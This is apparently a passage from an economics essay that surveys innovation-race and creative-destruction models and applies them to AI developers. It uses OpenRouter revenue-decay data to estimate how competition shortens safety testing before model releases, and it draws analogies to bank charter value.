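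*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can use any version of the technology up to its own level. The most powerful version it can build is the one it understands least, and a version one step below is safer. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

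A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by $e$, which is between 0 and 1. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a state that uses the most advanced version of the technology it knows has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 percent for a version one step below. Suppose the most basic version has no effect 86 percent of the time.

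If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, so at $e=0.5$ the expected loss from waiting is 0.25. If one state tries the basic version once and then goes back to waiting, it has a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of victory. Its expected loss falls to $0.01+0.86\times0.25=0.225$, so it takes the risk. At $e=0.1$, the expected loss is 0.05 from waiting and 0.053 from trying, so both states wait and the race is perfectly safe.

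A laggard at level 1 faces worse odds. The basic version is at the limit of the laggard's knowledge, so a single try carries an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory. If the leader does nothing in that period, trying is worthwhile only if the laggard expects waiting to lead to an outcome at least 79 percent as bad as a disaster. A laggard will wait if it doesn't much mind losing or if its technology hardly ever works.

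This is why Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. When $e$ is high and the basic version works often enough, the laggard gambles, and the risk of disaster falls if it catches up. When $e$ is lower or the basic version works less often, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. In the precipice model with public capabilities, the risk is always highest when the teams are tied. Teams cannot wait and learn, so they can respond to a close rival only by taking fewer precautions.

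The most reckless moment in Stafford and colleagues' model can come well before the finish, when a capable laggard tries to use something it barely understands. They expect that if a race ended when one side gave up, effort and corner-cutting would be highest just before that point, but they leave this case for later work. Liu's leader behaves in a similar way.

Making the technology safer can encourage states to use it. In an example with $e=0.3$, if the most powerful available version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the states can settle on never using it before they have mastered the technology. Below about 17 percent, they always use it. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely. Further cuts would make a disaster less likely, because the states would already be using the most powerful version they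 had.

### A sprint to deploy first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes closest to predicting a reckless sprint. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs $I$, and the AGI is safe with probability $\pi$, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe AGI is worth $V$, all of which goes to the player that deploys first, and an unsafe one costs both players $D$. The first player's payoff is $\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$, and the second player's is $-(1-\pi)D$. The cost of disaster is the same in both, so being first is better whenever

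$$V>\frac{I}{\pi},$$

however large $D$ is. For deployment to be worth more than nothing to the player that does it, $V$ has to be above $(I+(1-\pi)D)/\pi$. If $\pi$ is 0.8, $I$ is 10 and $D$ is 1,000, these thresholds are 12.5 and 262.5. Between them lies what the paper calls the suicide region, where a player would deploy at an expected loss to avoid coming second.

A player that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. In the same example, if it believes that its rival's AGI would be safe with probability 0.79 rather than 0.8, the lower threshold falls from 12.5 to zero, because the player now thinks that deploying first would itself reduce the danger.

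In the paper, the sprint occurs when the players can monitor each other perfectly. If a leader knows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can ignore the race and spend that time on safety. But a slower player that sees its rival is nearly ready may deploy an unsafe system first. Perfect monitoring would then delay the danger and concentrate it at the end of the race. The paper makes this part of the argument only in words. Its thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, and it does not calculate how the players' precautions change as that moment approaches.

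The cost of disaster drops out because the model assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys immediately and just as dangerously. At $V=100$ in the example, deploying first is worth $-130$ and coming second $-200$. But if a player's restraint led its rival to wait another year too, and this raised $\pi$ to 0.9, coming second would be worth $-100$. The player would then rather wait and lose than deploy now and win. The paper assumes that rivals have no time to respond this way once a race has begun.

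### The conditions for a sprint

A sprint is most likely when competitors can see everyone's progress, can recognise the finish, and are still close together when they reach it. In Lee and Wilde's race there is no progress to see, so spending stays flat. Grossman and Shapiro's two stages make progress visible and give the race a recognisable end, as the last period does in Rasmusen's model. In these last two models, effort near the end is greatest if the rivals are level.

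The three conditions can work against each other. If progress is visible, a follower can see when its position is hopeless. In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues and of Liu, it then quits, so there is no close finish. A close finish is more likely if luck can still change the order late in the race, as in Grossman and Shapiro's model, or if rivals learn of each other's progress slowly.

Even when all three conditions hold, the staged-race models predict only a surge of effort, which becomes a reckless sprint if it takes effort away from testing. Stafford and colleagues include danger in their model, but their players may be most reckless when one of them is behind. *Strategic Preemption* argues that the endgame is dangerous but doesn't model the approach to it.

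## How do firms compete when every lead is temporary?

*A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1992) describes an economy where every invention eventually gives way to a better one, so competitors have no recognisable finish to sprint towards. "Creative destruction" is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for this process, in which a new product earns its maker a rent by destroying the rent of the product it replaces.

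A lead that earns a rent $\pi$ and ends with hazard rate $h$ is still worth $\pi/(r+h)$. But $h$ now comes from other firms' research, so it depends on how much research is worth doing for those firms.

Suppose a lead earns $100 million a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and a firm can get a hazard rate of 0.1 by spending $20 million a year on research. An innovation then costs $200 million on average. Outsiders keep entering as long as a lead is worth more than that, and each entrant raises their combined hazard rate, $h$. Entry stops when $h$ reaches 0.45, because a lead is then worth $200 million. If research becomes twice as productive, an innovation costs $100 million and $h$ rises to 0.95, so the average lead lasts about a year instead of just over two.

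A larger rent also speeds up turnover. If the rent doubles to $200 million a year and an innovation still costs $200 million, $h$ again rises to 0.95. A lead is worth no more than before, because competitors replace leaders sooner, which offsets the whole increase in rent.

### Steady research is partly an assumption

In Aghion and Howitt's model, firms do less research today if they expect more of it later. Suppose researchers are scarce, so that the cost of an innovation rises in proportion to the amount of research under way, and that an innovation costs $200 million when $h$ is 0.45. If firms expect $h$ to be 0.95 once the next product is out, a lead in that product will be worth only $100 million. They therefore cut research until an innovation costs $100 million, which lowers today's $h$ to 0.225. One product earlier, firms that foresee this low level of research expect a lead to be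 worth $364 million, so they raise $h$ to 0.82.

Busy and quiet generations could therefore alternate. Economists usually leave this out by looking for a stationary equilibrium, in which every generation gets the same amount of research (an $h$ of 0.45 in the example). Such an equilibrium exists, but the research it predicts is steady partly because economists chose to look for a steady solution. Aghion and Howitt themselves found that under some conditions research can switch forever between a high and a low level. It can even stop, if firms expect so much research after the next innovation that none of them thinks the innovation is worth making.

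Research may also be unsteady because results take time. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study a race for an innovation that may turn out to be impossible. If firms learn at once whether their research has worked, they invest at a constant rate until they are pessimistic enough to give up for good. If results arrive after a long enough lag, firms invest less over time and sometimes pause.

### Why a leader may do less research than its challengers

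Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (1985) models a sequence of innovations in which one incumbent competes with several challengers. The firms are equally able, but a challenger soon displaces each winner because the incumbent has less to gain from innovating. Its new profits would partly replace those it already earns, which economists call the replacement effect.

Suppose customers spend $500 million a year on a product and each version is 25 percent better than the last. A leader one step ahead keeps about a fifth of that revenue, or $100 million, as profit. If it also invents the next version, it can charge about 56 percent more than cost and keep $180 million. The invention therefore adds $80 million a year to the leader's profits, but would bring an outsider $100 million. At an $h$ of 0.45, the outsider's gain is worth $200 million, which matches the cost of an innovation,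 while the leader's is worth only $160 million. So the leader does no research, and an outsider eventually overtakes it. The difference grows with the size of the step. If each version is twice as good as the last, the leader gains $125 million a year and the outsider $250 million.

Other assumptions give the leader the stronger incentive. Giovannetti (2001), in *Perpetual Leapfrogging in Bertrand Duopoly*, describes Gilbert and Newbery's result that a monopolist patents an invention first to keep a challenger out. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year. If a rival entered with a similar product, the monopolist would earn $20 million and the rival $60 million. The monopolist would pay up to $80 million a year for the patent and the rival only $60 million, because competition would reduce their combined profit by $20 million. This argument is strongest when somebody is sure to get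 the patent soon. If nobody knows when the invention will come, a monopolist that does no research can keep earning $100 million a year until it does.

Parra (2019) finds that the replacement effect can also reverse when a patent gives strong protection against future innovations, because outsiders must then partly account for the rent they would destroy. Such reversals are common in this field. In *Patent Races with a Sequence of Innovations*, the working-paper version of her 1985 article, Reinganum complained that economists kept overturning one another's results by swapping one plausible assumption for another.

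### Escaping a level rival

In models where an outsider can jump straight to the front, two firms are never level. In the step-by-step model of Aghion and colleagues, each industry has two firms, which become level when the laggard catches up. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it would earn by innovating and what it earns now, and this depends on whether it is ahead, level or behind.

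In the simplest version of the model, the largest possible lead is one step, so the leader does no research. This is a fair approximation when innovations are very large, because a leader then already earns nearly all it could. A firm that wants a hazard rate of $x$ pays $\beta x^2/2$ a year, so each increase in speed costs more than the one before. If $\Gamma_0$ is the extra yearly profit from moving ahead of a level rival and $\Gamma_{-1}$ the extra profit from drawing level, then the hazard rates of a level firm, $x_0$, and of a laggard, $x_1$, satisfy

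$$\frac{x_0^2}{2}+rx_0=\frac{\Gamma_0}{\beta},\qquad \frac{x_1^2}{2}+(r+x_0)x_1=\frac{\Gamma_{-1}}{\beta}+\frac{x_0^2}{2}.$$

Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year and a laggard earns nothing, with $\beta$ at $500 million and an interest rate of 5 percent. Two firms that are level might compete mildly and earn $40 million each, or undercut each other until neither earns anything.

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
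|---|---|---|
| Research by each level firm, per year | $49 million | $85 million |
| Research by a laggard, per year | $20 million | $13 million |
| Average time the firms stay level | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Average time one firm leads | 3.6 years | 4.4 years |

Fierce competition makes firms that are level with each other do more research, because it removes their current profits without reducing the reward for getting ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the motive to escape competition. A firm that is behind does less research, since catching up no longer brings immediate profit, but it still does some because it has to catch up before it can lead.

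When competition is fierce, the two firms together spend $171 million a year for about ten months, and then the laggard alone spends $13 million a year for more than four years. So continuing competition can also produce bursts of effort, which recur whenever the firms draw level.

The bursts depend on large innovations. Aghion and colleagues show that when innovations are very small, leaders and firms level with their rivals do nearly the same amount of research. They also solved the model on a computer for medium-sized innovations, which each cut the labour needed to make a product by about 12 percent. They chose this figure to match growth and research spending in the United States after the Second World War. At this size, level firms again do more research than leaders, but leaders still do some.

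Imitation shortens a lead further. If a laggard in the fierce example can also catch up by free imitation, with a hazard rate of 0.5, the research spending of each level firm falls from $85 million a year to $21 million. But the firms are now level about half the time instead of a sixth of it, and a better version arrives every 3.6 years instead of every 5.2. If imitation is much easier than this, progress slows again, and if a lead vanishes almost at once, no firm does any research. So rewards that decay faster don't always put more pressure on firms to hurry.

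### Pushing hardest with a lead to secure

In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, with effort and luck determining how many innovations separate them. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to have a chance of securing a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting out of reach. Hörner found that competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest.

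One explanation is that a step taken when the firms are close may soon be undone, while a step taken when they are further apart can decide whether the other firm keeps trying. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) builds a similar idea into a model of economic growth. A follower one step behind can innovate as cheaply as the leader, but a follower two steps behind gives up because innovation has become too expensive. The leader earns the same yearly profit in both cases, so it takes the second step only to make its lead last.

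The security of a larger lead can be worth a lot. Suppose a one-step lead earns $100 million a year, the follower overtakes at a hazard rate of 0.5, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the leader does no research, its lead is worth $182 million. Suppose also that the follower stops doing research when it is two steps behind, and that the gap then shrinks back to one step at a hazard rate of 0.1. A two-step lead is then worth $788 million. The leader would gain $606 million from a second step, while the follower would gain only $182 million from overtaking. This reverses the replacement effect, because the leader now has more reason to innovate than the follower until it is two steps ahead and both stop.

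Piazza and Zheng's example is James Watt's 1769 patent on the separate condenser. Several engineers improved on Watt's steam engine, but according to Piazza and Zheng, none of the new designs reached the market until 1804, after the patent had expired, because they all needed the condenser.

Piazza and Zheng also looked at American companies that led one of the ten most research-intensive industries at some time between 1962 and 2018. A leader's research rises with its market share, then falls once the leader has more than about half the market. Its research also falls after about ten years in the lead. Leaders may work to secure their position and then relax, or the industry may have run out of good ideas by the time one company dominates it.

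The step-by-step model and Hörner's disagree about when effort peaks, and small changes in a model's parameters can matter as much as the choice of model. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) note in *Understanding perpetual R&D races* that, in theoretical models of these races, such changes can determine whether firms keep competing or one becomes entrenched.

The gap can also change the kind of research a firm does. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews lets firms on a quality ladder use a "crazy" method, a long shot that appeals to a follower far behind. If this method gets cheaper, followers try harder when the gap is large but less hard when it is small, because falling far behind now harms them less. Moving far ahead also becomes less profitable for the leader. As with the gambles in finite races, the risk is that the research fails, which need not endanger anyone else.

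### When leapfrogging goes on for ever

Leads can also change hands without much of a race. In Giovannetti's model, two firms sell the same product, and customers buy from whichever charges less. In each period, a firm can pay for a new technology that lowers its costs, such as the latest generation of computer processors. If both upgrade, they have the same costs and price competition wipes out their profits. They can avoid this by taking turns. The firm with higher costs upgrades and takes the lead while the other waits, and then they switch roles.

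The firm that is behind has more to gain from upgrading. The firm with lower costs sets its price just below its rival's costs. If the leader upgrades, its rival's costs don't change, so the price and sales stay the same. If the follower upgrades, it has to undercut the old leader, so the price falls and customers buy more. Upgrading would increase either firm's margin per unit by the same amount, but the follower would earn that increase on more units.

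Whether firms keep taking turns in the lead forever depends on how much more people buy as the price falls. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, which is 1 if a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1 percent. Suppose customers spend $100 million per period and each technology is 25 percent more efficient than the last. At an elasticity of 1, spending stays at $100 million however cheap the product gets, so each upgrade brings in $20 million. If upgrading costs less than that, the firms can keep overtaking each other indefinitely.

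At a demand elasticity of 0.5, buyers spend less in total as the price falls. An upgrade brings in $20 million in one round, $17.9 million in the next and $16 million in the one after, while the cost of upgrading stays the same. Eventually neither firm upgrades, and the last one that did remains the leader. A competition for temporary leads can therefore end with a permanent winner, even though its rules include no final prize.

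The new technology in this model is always available to buy, so neither firm has to invent it or worry that the other will find it first. The results apply better to adopting new equipment than to research with an uncertain outcome.

### From research effort to precautions

Like most innovation models, these contain no safety choice, so they only predict how much firms spend on research or when they upgrade. If research takes people away from testing, the stationary equilibrium of Aghion and Howitt implies the same amount of corner-cutting in every generation, as the hypothesis predicts. But under the same assumption, most corner-cutting would occur when firms are level in the step-by-step model, and when a lead is about to become secure or a laggard is about to fall far behind in Hörner's.

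A quiet period after a burst can still be unsafe. In the fierce example, the firms spend about ten months developing the version that breaks the tie, and customers then use it for more than four years before the laggard catches up. A fault that the winner missed in its hurry could do damage throughout that time, unless the winner uses its lead to look for it.

Precautions may also depend on who does the innovating. When outsiders can enter freely, as in the first example, they keep entering until research only breaks even. An outsider therefore has no expected profits to lose in a disaster, while the incumbent has a lead worth $200 million. If disasters hurt the whole industry, the firms doing the research would have the least reason to prevent them.

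In an extension of their model, Aghion and colleagues let a firm keep an invention off the market so that its follower cannot learn from it. Leaders sometimes do this, but never when their latest invention puts them only one step ahead. The delay would also give them time to test the invention before releasing it.

Delay also costs little in Giovannetti's model. With an elasticity of 1, an upgrade cost of $12 million and firms that discount each period by 5 percent, a firm whose turn it is to upgrade expects future profits worth about $82 million. If it unexpectedly spends one more period testing the new equipment, the other firm doesn't upgrade, because it expected the first firm to do so, and if both upgraded neither would earn anything to cover the cost. The first firm still gets its turn, and the tests cost it about $4 million in postponed profits. But if the other firm, the current leader,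 knew about the delay in advance, it would have reason to upgrade, since that would raise its profit for the period from $20 million to $36 million.

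## How much testing does a decaying reward discourage?

In Giovannetti's model, a firm loses little by testing for an extra period because its rival waits for its turn. AI developers cannot count on their rivals to wait. Zhang and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company. Each of the four flagship models they examined faced a new rival of similar or greater ability more than once every two weeks. A developer that delays a release for another month of tests is likely to lose some of the weeks when the model would sell best.

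### How fast AI models lose their revenue

The product in this study is a model version, or one set of trained weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). Unlike a machine, it doesn't wear out, because its abilities stay the same after release. Zhang and colleagues used archived web pages to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They call a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of available versions when it entered the market.

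Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the main measurement starts in the version's fourth week. The median frontier version then loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty weeks and 96 percent within a year. The central estimate of the rate of decline is 3.2 log points a year. Continuous decline at that rate leaves $e^{-3.2}$, or about 4 percent, of the starting share after one year. Other ways of measuring the decline give rates between 2.4 and 3.6.

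Zhang and colleagues estimated who takes the lost share by using older versions with unchanged prices as a baseline. They attribute about four fifths of a frontier version's first-year loss to newer versions from rival companies, and almost none of it to price cuts. The developer's own newer versions account for 10 to 14 percent, or about a third if customers prefer to stay with the same company. The estimate for rivals is somewhat uncertain, partly because it rests on only 28 versions that were still on sale after a year. Defining the frontier differently lowers the estimate to about two thirds.

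A model version sometimes loses revenue mainly because its own developer releases a newer one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue on the marketplace in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic would have kept any customers who moved to the successor, so a version's revenue can collapse without an equal loss to its developer.

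A developer's lead in capability lasts much longer than a version's revenue. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 releases that moved a developer up relative to the five leading companies. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations of capability in the month of release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Their estimates of the rate of decline are mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 log points a year, so a lead takes 12 to 17 months to halve. These estimates are imprecise, and one has a 90 percent interval of 0.17 to 1.42. The developer's share of revenue showed no measurable decline in the year after such a release.

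OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models, because they can do so by changing one line of text and many use several models at once. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to switch more slowly. The data also exclude the developers' own consumer products, but an old model probably loses users there at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because companies usually make a new model the default on the day they release it.

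The speed also depends on what customers use a model for. A frontier version's share of programming work halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play in about seven months, while its share of translation doesn't fall in the first year. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it has a large effect on the overall figure.

A falling share doesn't always mean falling revenue, either. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version that survived the year earned only 8 percent less at the end of it. The marketplace probably grew faster than the whole industry. If it had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

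### A race between releases

Zhang and colleagues also use their estimates in a game between two equal developers. The research frontier advances steadily, and each month each developer either releases a version at the frontier or lets its current version age. A release has a fixed cost, which covers evaluation, safety work and setting up the service. The game has these equilibria:

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per developer per year | Months from a rival's release to one's own | Changes of lead per year |
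|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.6% or 0.8% | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 |

The developers never release in the same month, and they take turns in the lead, because pulling ahead gains more share than falling behind loses. When three equal developers each have 27 percent of sales, one that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead raises its share to 46 percent, while one that falls equally far behind drops to 14 percent. Spending half the time ahead and half behind averages 30 percent, more than the 27 percent from always keeping level. For costs between 1 and 3 percent, Zhang and colleagues found no equilibrium of this kind, because each developer's best reply keeps changing the other's.

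Leadership on OpenRouter is more stable than in the game. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, although its typical frontier release came a week after a rival's. The game leaves out advantages one developer might have over the other, such as a better-known brand.

If safety work makes each release more expensive, developers release less often. When the cost of a release rises from 0.6 to 4 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer goes from four releases a year to one and a half, though its yearly spending on releases rises from 2.4 to 6 percent of that revenue. But neither developer can skimp on safety work in this game, because the cost of a release is fixed and paying it takes no time.

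Competition speeds up releases. At a cost of 0.6 percent, two competing developers each release four versions a year, but they would each release three if they maximised their joint profit. A planner who also counted the benefits to customers would want twelve, or six under a different estimate of how much customers gain. The game leaves out the risk that a release causes a disaster, so it doesn't show that more frequent releases would be better overall.

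### The testing hurdle

A simple model can illustrate how decay affects the length of testing, though Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation. Suppose a developer has finished a system and can test it for $T$ weeks before release. Let $S(T)$ be the chance that a release after $T$ weeks of testing avoids disaster. The developer gets a reward $V$ if the release avoids disaster and nothing if it doesn't.

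First let the reward be a single prize, which a rival may win while the developer is still testing. The rival arrives at a hazard rate of $h$, and the interest rate is $r$. The expected value of testing for $T$ weeks is

$$V\,S(T)\,e^{-(r+h)T}.$$

More testing raises $S(T)$ but gives the rival more time. The developer does best to stop when

$$\frac{S'(T)}{S(T)} = r+h.$$

The left side is the proportional gain in safety from a little more testing, and the right side is the proportional cost of the delay. If the reward instead decays at a rate of $\delta$ while the developer tests, the expected value is $V\,S(T)\,e^{-(r+\delta)T}$, and the developer stops when

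$$\frac{S'(T)}{S(T)} = r+\delta.$$

The right side in each case is the testing hurdle, the proportional gain in safety that one more week of testing must bring for a developer to accept the delay. The size of the reward cancels out, so doubling $V$ doesn't change how long a developer tests.

With an interest rate of 10 percent a year and a decay rate of 3.2 a year, the hurdle is 3.3 a year, or about 6.3 percent a week. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 80 percent, another week of testing has to raise it to about 85 percent to be worthwhile. In a race for one prize, the hurdle is 0.7 percent a week if the developer expects a rival in four years, but 23 percent if it expects one in a month.

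How much testing a decaying reward discourages depends on how quickly tests find faults. The table assumes that an untested system has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and that every two weeks of testing halves the remaining risk.

| Situation | Hurdle per week | Weeks of testing | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals and no decay | 0.2% | 13.0 | 0.6% |
| One prize, rival expected in four years | 0.7% | 9.4 | 1.9% |
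| Decaying reward | 6.3% | 3.4 | 15% |
| One prize, rival expected in a month | 23% | 0.6 | 40% |

The developer with the decaying reward skips almost ten of the thirteen weeks it would have spent on testing without competition, and it does so for every version. The single-prize developer skips fewer than four weeks when its rival is far away and more than twelve when its rival is close. Both developers skip the same amount of testing when the single-prize developer expects a rival in about sixteen weeks.

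These results fit the hypothesis only if the rival's hazard rate rises as the race goes on, which it doesn't in Lee and Wilde's model.

When rewards decay, the risk also accumulates with each version released. Three versions with a 15 percent risk each have a combined risk of 40 percent, the same as the last-minute release in the table, and a fourth raises it to 49 percent. Faster tests reduce the risk in both kinds of contest. If every week of testing halved the risk, the developer with the decaying reward would stop testing at a risk of 8 percent, and the one with a rival a month away would stop at 25 percent.

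### When the decay begins

The hurdle of 6.3 percent assumes that a finished system loses value even before its release. If decay starts only at release, $\delta$ drops out of the hurdle, because the developer earns the same revenue in the same pattern whenever it releases, and waiting costs it only interest. A film that makes most of its money in its first month, for example, loses little if the studio postpones it by a month, unless a similar film comes out first. Without decay before release, the hurdle would be 0.2 percent a week, and the developer would test for thirteen weeks, as if it had no rivals.

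The decline in revenue after release fits both assumptions, because a version gets older while its rivals get better. But the demand estimates of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a finished version loses value during testing. In these estimates, an extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen, and the frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year. A version whose abilities stay fixed during testing therefore loses about 5 percent of its potential share each week. Using this figure instead of the measured decay gives a hurdle of 5.5 percent.

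Their release game assumes the opposite about the version awaiting release. A developer can always release at the current frontier, however long it has waited, so delay hurts only because customers use its older version in the meantime. Real developers may fall between these two assumptions. They can add recent improvements to a system during testing, but may then have to repeat some of the tests. Tests that run while the developer is still training the system needn't delay its release.

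Even if the decay does begin before release, 3.2 may be the wrong rate. If only losses to rivals count, $\delta$ is about 2.6, since rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. Growth in the market also reduces the cost of a delay, because the version's revenue in dollars then falls more slowly than its share. If the market grows at a rate of $g$, the hurdle becomes $r+\delta-g$. The main alternatives are:

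| What the developer loses by waiting | Hurdle per week |
|---|---|
| Share of programming work | 8.3% |
| Share of all revenue | 6.3% |
| Share of all revenue, counting only losses to rivals | 5.1% |
| Revenue in dollars, if the market grows like OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue | 3.5–4.2% |
| Share of role-play | 2.6% |
| Revenue in dollars, if the market grows like OpenRouter | 1.5% |
| A lead in capability | 1.2–1.5% |
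| Nothing but interest | 0.2% |

The row for a capability lead probably overstates the pressure to test less. A company can research its next system while it tests the current one, so the extra week of testing need not delay that research by a week. Its lead would shrink only if testing and research competed for the same people or computers.

A hurdle of around 4 percent may therefore be more realistic for a company that thinks only about the revenue from its next version. In the example with a 50 percent initial risk, such a company would test for about 4.5 weeks, leaving a risk of 10 percent.

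### Having more to lose than one version

So far, a disaster has cost the developer only the version that caused it. A real developer might also lose the customers for its later versions, its licence to operate or its best staff. Let $B$ be its future business value, the present value of the later profits that a disaster would destroy, and suppose that a longer test doesn't change $B$. The expected value of testing for $T$ weeks is now

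$$S(T)\left[V e^{-(r+\delta)T}+B\right],$$

and the hurdle becomes

$$(r+\delta)\,\frac{V e^{-(r+\delta)T}}{V e^{-(r+\delta)T}+B}.$$

If the future business is worth nine times as much as the version, the initial hurdle is a tenth of what it would be without that business, or 0.63 percent a week. A week's delay still reduces the version's value by 6.3 percent, but the version is only a tenth of what the developer could lose in a disaster. The hurdle also falls as testing goes on, to 0.35 percent after ten weeks, because the version loses value and the future business doesn't.

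In the earlier example, the developer now tests for 11.5 weeks instead of 3.4, and the remaining risk falls from 15 percent to 0.9 percent. But a developer with the same future business and no competition would test for almost 20 weeks. Competition still makes the developer skip about eight weeks of testing, not many fewer than the ten it skipped before. Skipping these later weeks matters less because earlier testing has already found most of the faults.

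The figure of nine is made up, but the measured decay of capability leads gives some idea of what is plausible. Suppose a developer earns $V$ from each of four versions a year and its position erodes at 0.6 a year. Its future business is then worth $4V/(0.1+0.6)$, or 5.7 versions, by the formula for the value of a temporary lead, and the initial hurdle is 0.95 percent. If its position eroded as fast as a single version's revenue share, its future business would be worth only 1.2 versions and the hurdle would be 2.9 percent.

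A developer therefore loses more from a delay when each version loses value quickly, and more from a disaster when its whole position is lasting. The evidence from OpenRouter suggests that AI developers have short-lived products but longer-lived positions, which would make them more careful than the twelve-week half-life alone implies.

Future business may not protect against a sprint for a single prize if losing the race would end that business too. Suppose the developer expects a rival in a month. If it would keep its other business after losing, its initial hurdle falls from 23 to 2.3 percent. If it would lose that business as well, as it might if the prize were control of the whole market, the hurdle stays at 23 percent. Both a disaster and a delay then put the future business at risk, so it just makes the prize larger.

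The restraint is also weaker if a disaster would destroy only part of the business. If the developer expected to keep 90 percent of it afterward, the initial hurdle would be 3.3 percent instead of 0.63. And a developer has less to protect if a rival's disaster could ruin the market for everyone.

Future business also gives developers a reason to maintain versions already on the market. Zhang and colleagues find that a version has earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter by the time its developer announces its retirement, typically eleven months after release. The developer usually keeps it running until the sixteenth month. A fault discovered in those last months threatens only a small part of the version's revenue, so a developer with no later business to protect would have little reason to repair it.

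### Banks with less to lose

Economists have studied a similar restraint in banking. A bank's charter value, or franchise value, is what the right to stay in business is worth to its owners, who lose it if the bank fails. But deposit insurance gives them a reason to gamble, because they keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds, while the insurer covers much of the loss if the bank collapses.

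Suppose a gamble has a 90 percent chance of earning a bank an extra $8 million and a 10 percent chance of closing it. The average gain is $7.2 million, and the average loss is a tenth of the charter's value. A bank with a charter worth $100 million is better off avoiding the gamble, but one with a charter worth $50 million is better off taking it. If competition reduces the value of charters, banks might become more reckless even though the gamble hasn't changed.

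Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of its first fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. By then, cash machines had helped banks enter one another's local markets, and other financial companies were offering close substitutes for bank accounts. Keeley hypothesized that stronger competition lowered charter values, and that banks responded by investing in riskier assets and holding less capital. He found that the decline in charter values during the 1960s and 1970s was associated with greater risk.

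This is better evidence for the effect of future business than the models alone, but it isn't decisive. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results. Being in trouble also makes a bank's charter less valuable, so some of the association could come from trouble lowering charter value rather than from low charter value encouraging risk.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, show that requiring a bank's owners to put more of their own money at risk can make the bank either more or less careful. If regulators required the owners of the bank with the $50 million charter to put in another $30 million, they would lose $80 million if the bank failed, so they would avoid the gamble. But holding that money is expensive, and if the cost reduced the charter's value to $35 million, the owners would have only $65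 million to lose and would gamble. Hellmann and colleagues propose also limiting the interest that banks can pay depositors, which would raise charter values by softening competition.

Rules for AI developers could cause the same problem. In the testing example, a rule that halved the value of future business from nine versions to four and a half would raise the initial hurdle from 0.63 to 1.15 percent. The rule could still make the developer safer if it required enough testing, but the developer would be less willing to test more than the rule required.

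*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition makes banks more prudent. Lower margins bring a bank closer to failure, and it may respond by making safer loans. The banking system still becomes less stable, because the lower margins add more risk than the safer loans remove. An AI developer that loses some of its profits might likewise become more careful and still be more likely to fail.

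AI developers' losses are also limited, although they have no equivalent of deposit insurance. Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe if the harm would exceed what it could pay. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer ten versions' worth of value and other people ninety. The developer's initial hurdle is 0.63 percent, but it would be 0.063 percent if the developer counted everybody's losses.

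### What customers can see

Unlike a bank that fails and loses its charter, an AI developer that skips a test loses nothing unless somebody finds out or something goes wrong. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied companies whose customers cannot judge a product until they have bought it. In their model, no court enforces a company's promises, but a company that secretly lowers its quality saves money once and then loses all its future customers, because customers tell one another.

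Competition can remove the reason to be honest even though every cheat gets caught. If the price just covers the cost of a good product, an honest company earns no rent, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler find that companies keep their promises only if the future rents they would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. The price therefore has to stay above the costs a company could avoid or recover by leaving the business.

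A developer can't recover money already spent on training a model, so the relevant margin in AI is roughly the price minus the cost of running the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate this margin for models with public weights, which other companies can also run, by comparing the developer's price with the cheapest other company's. They find a median margin of 73 percent. Such a margin could support a reputation for quality, but only while customers keep coming back to the developer.

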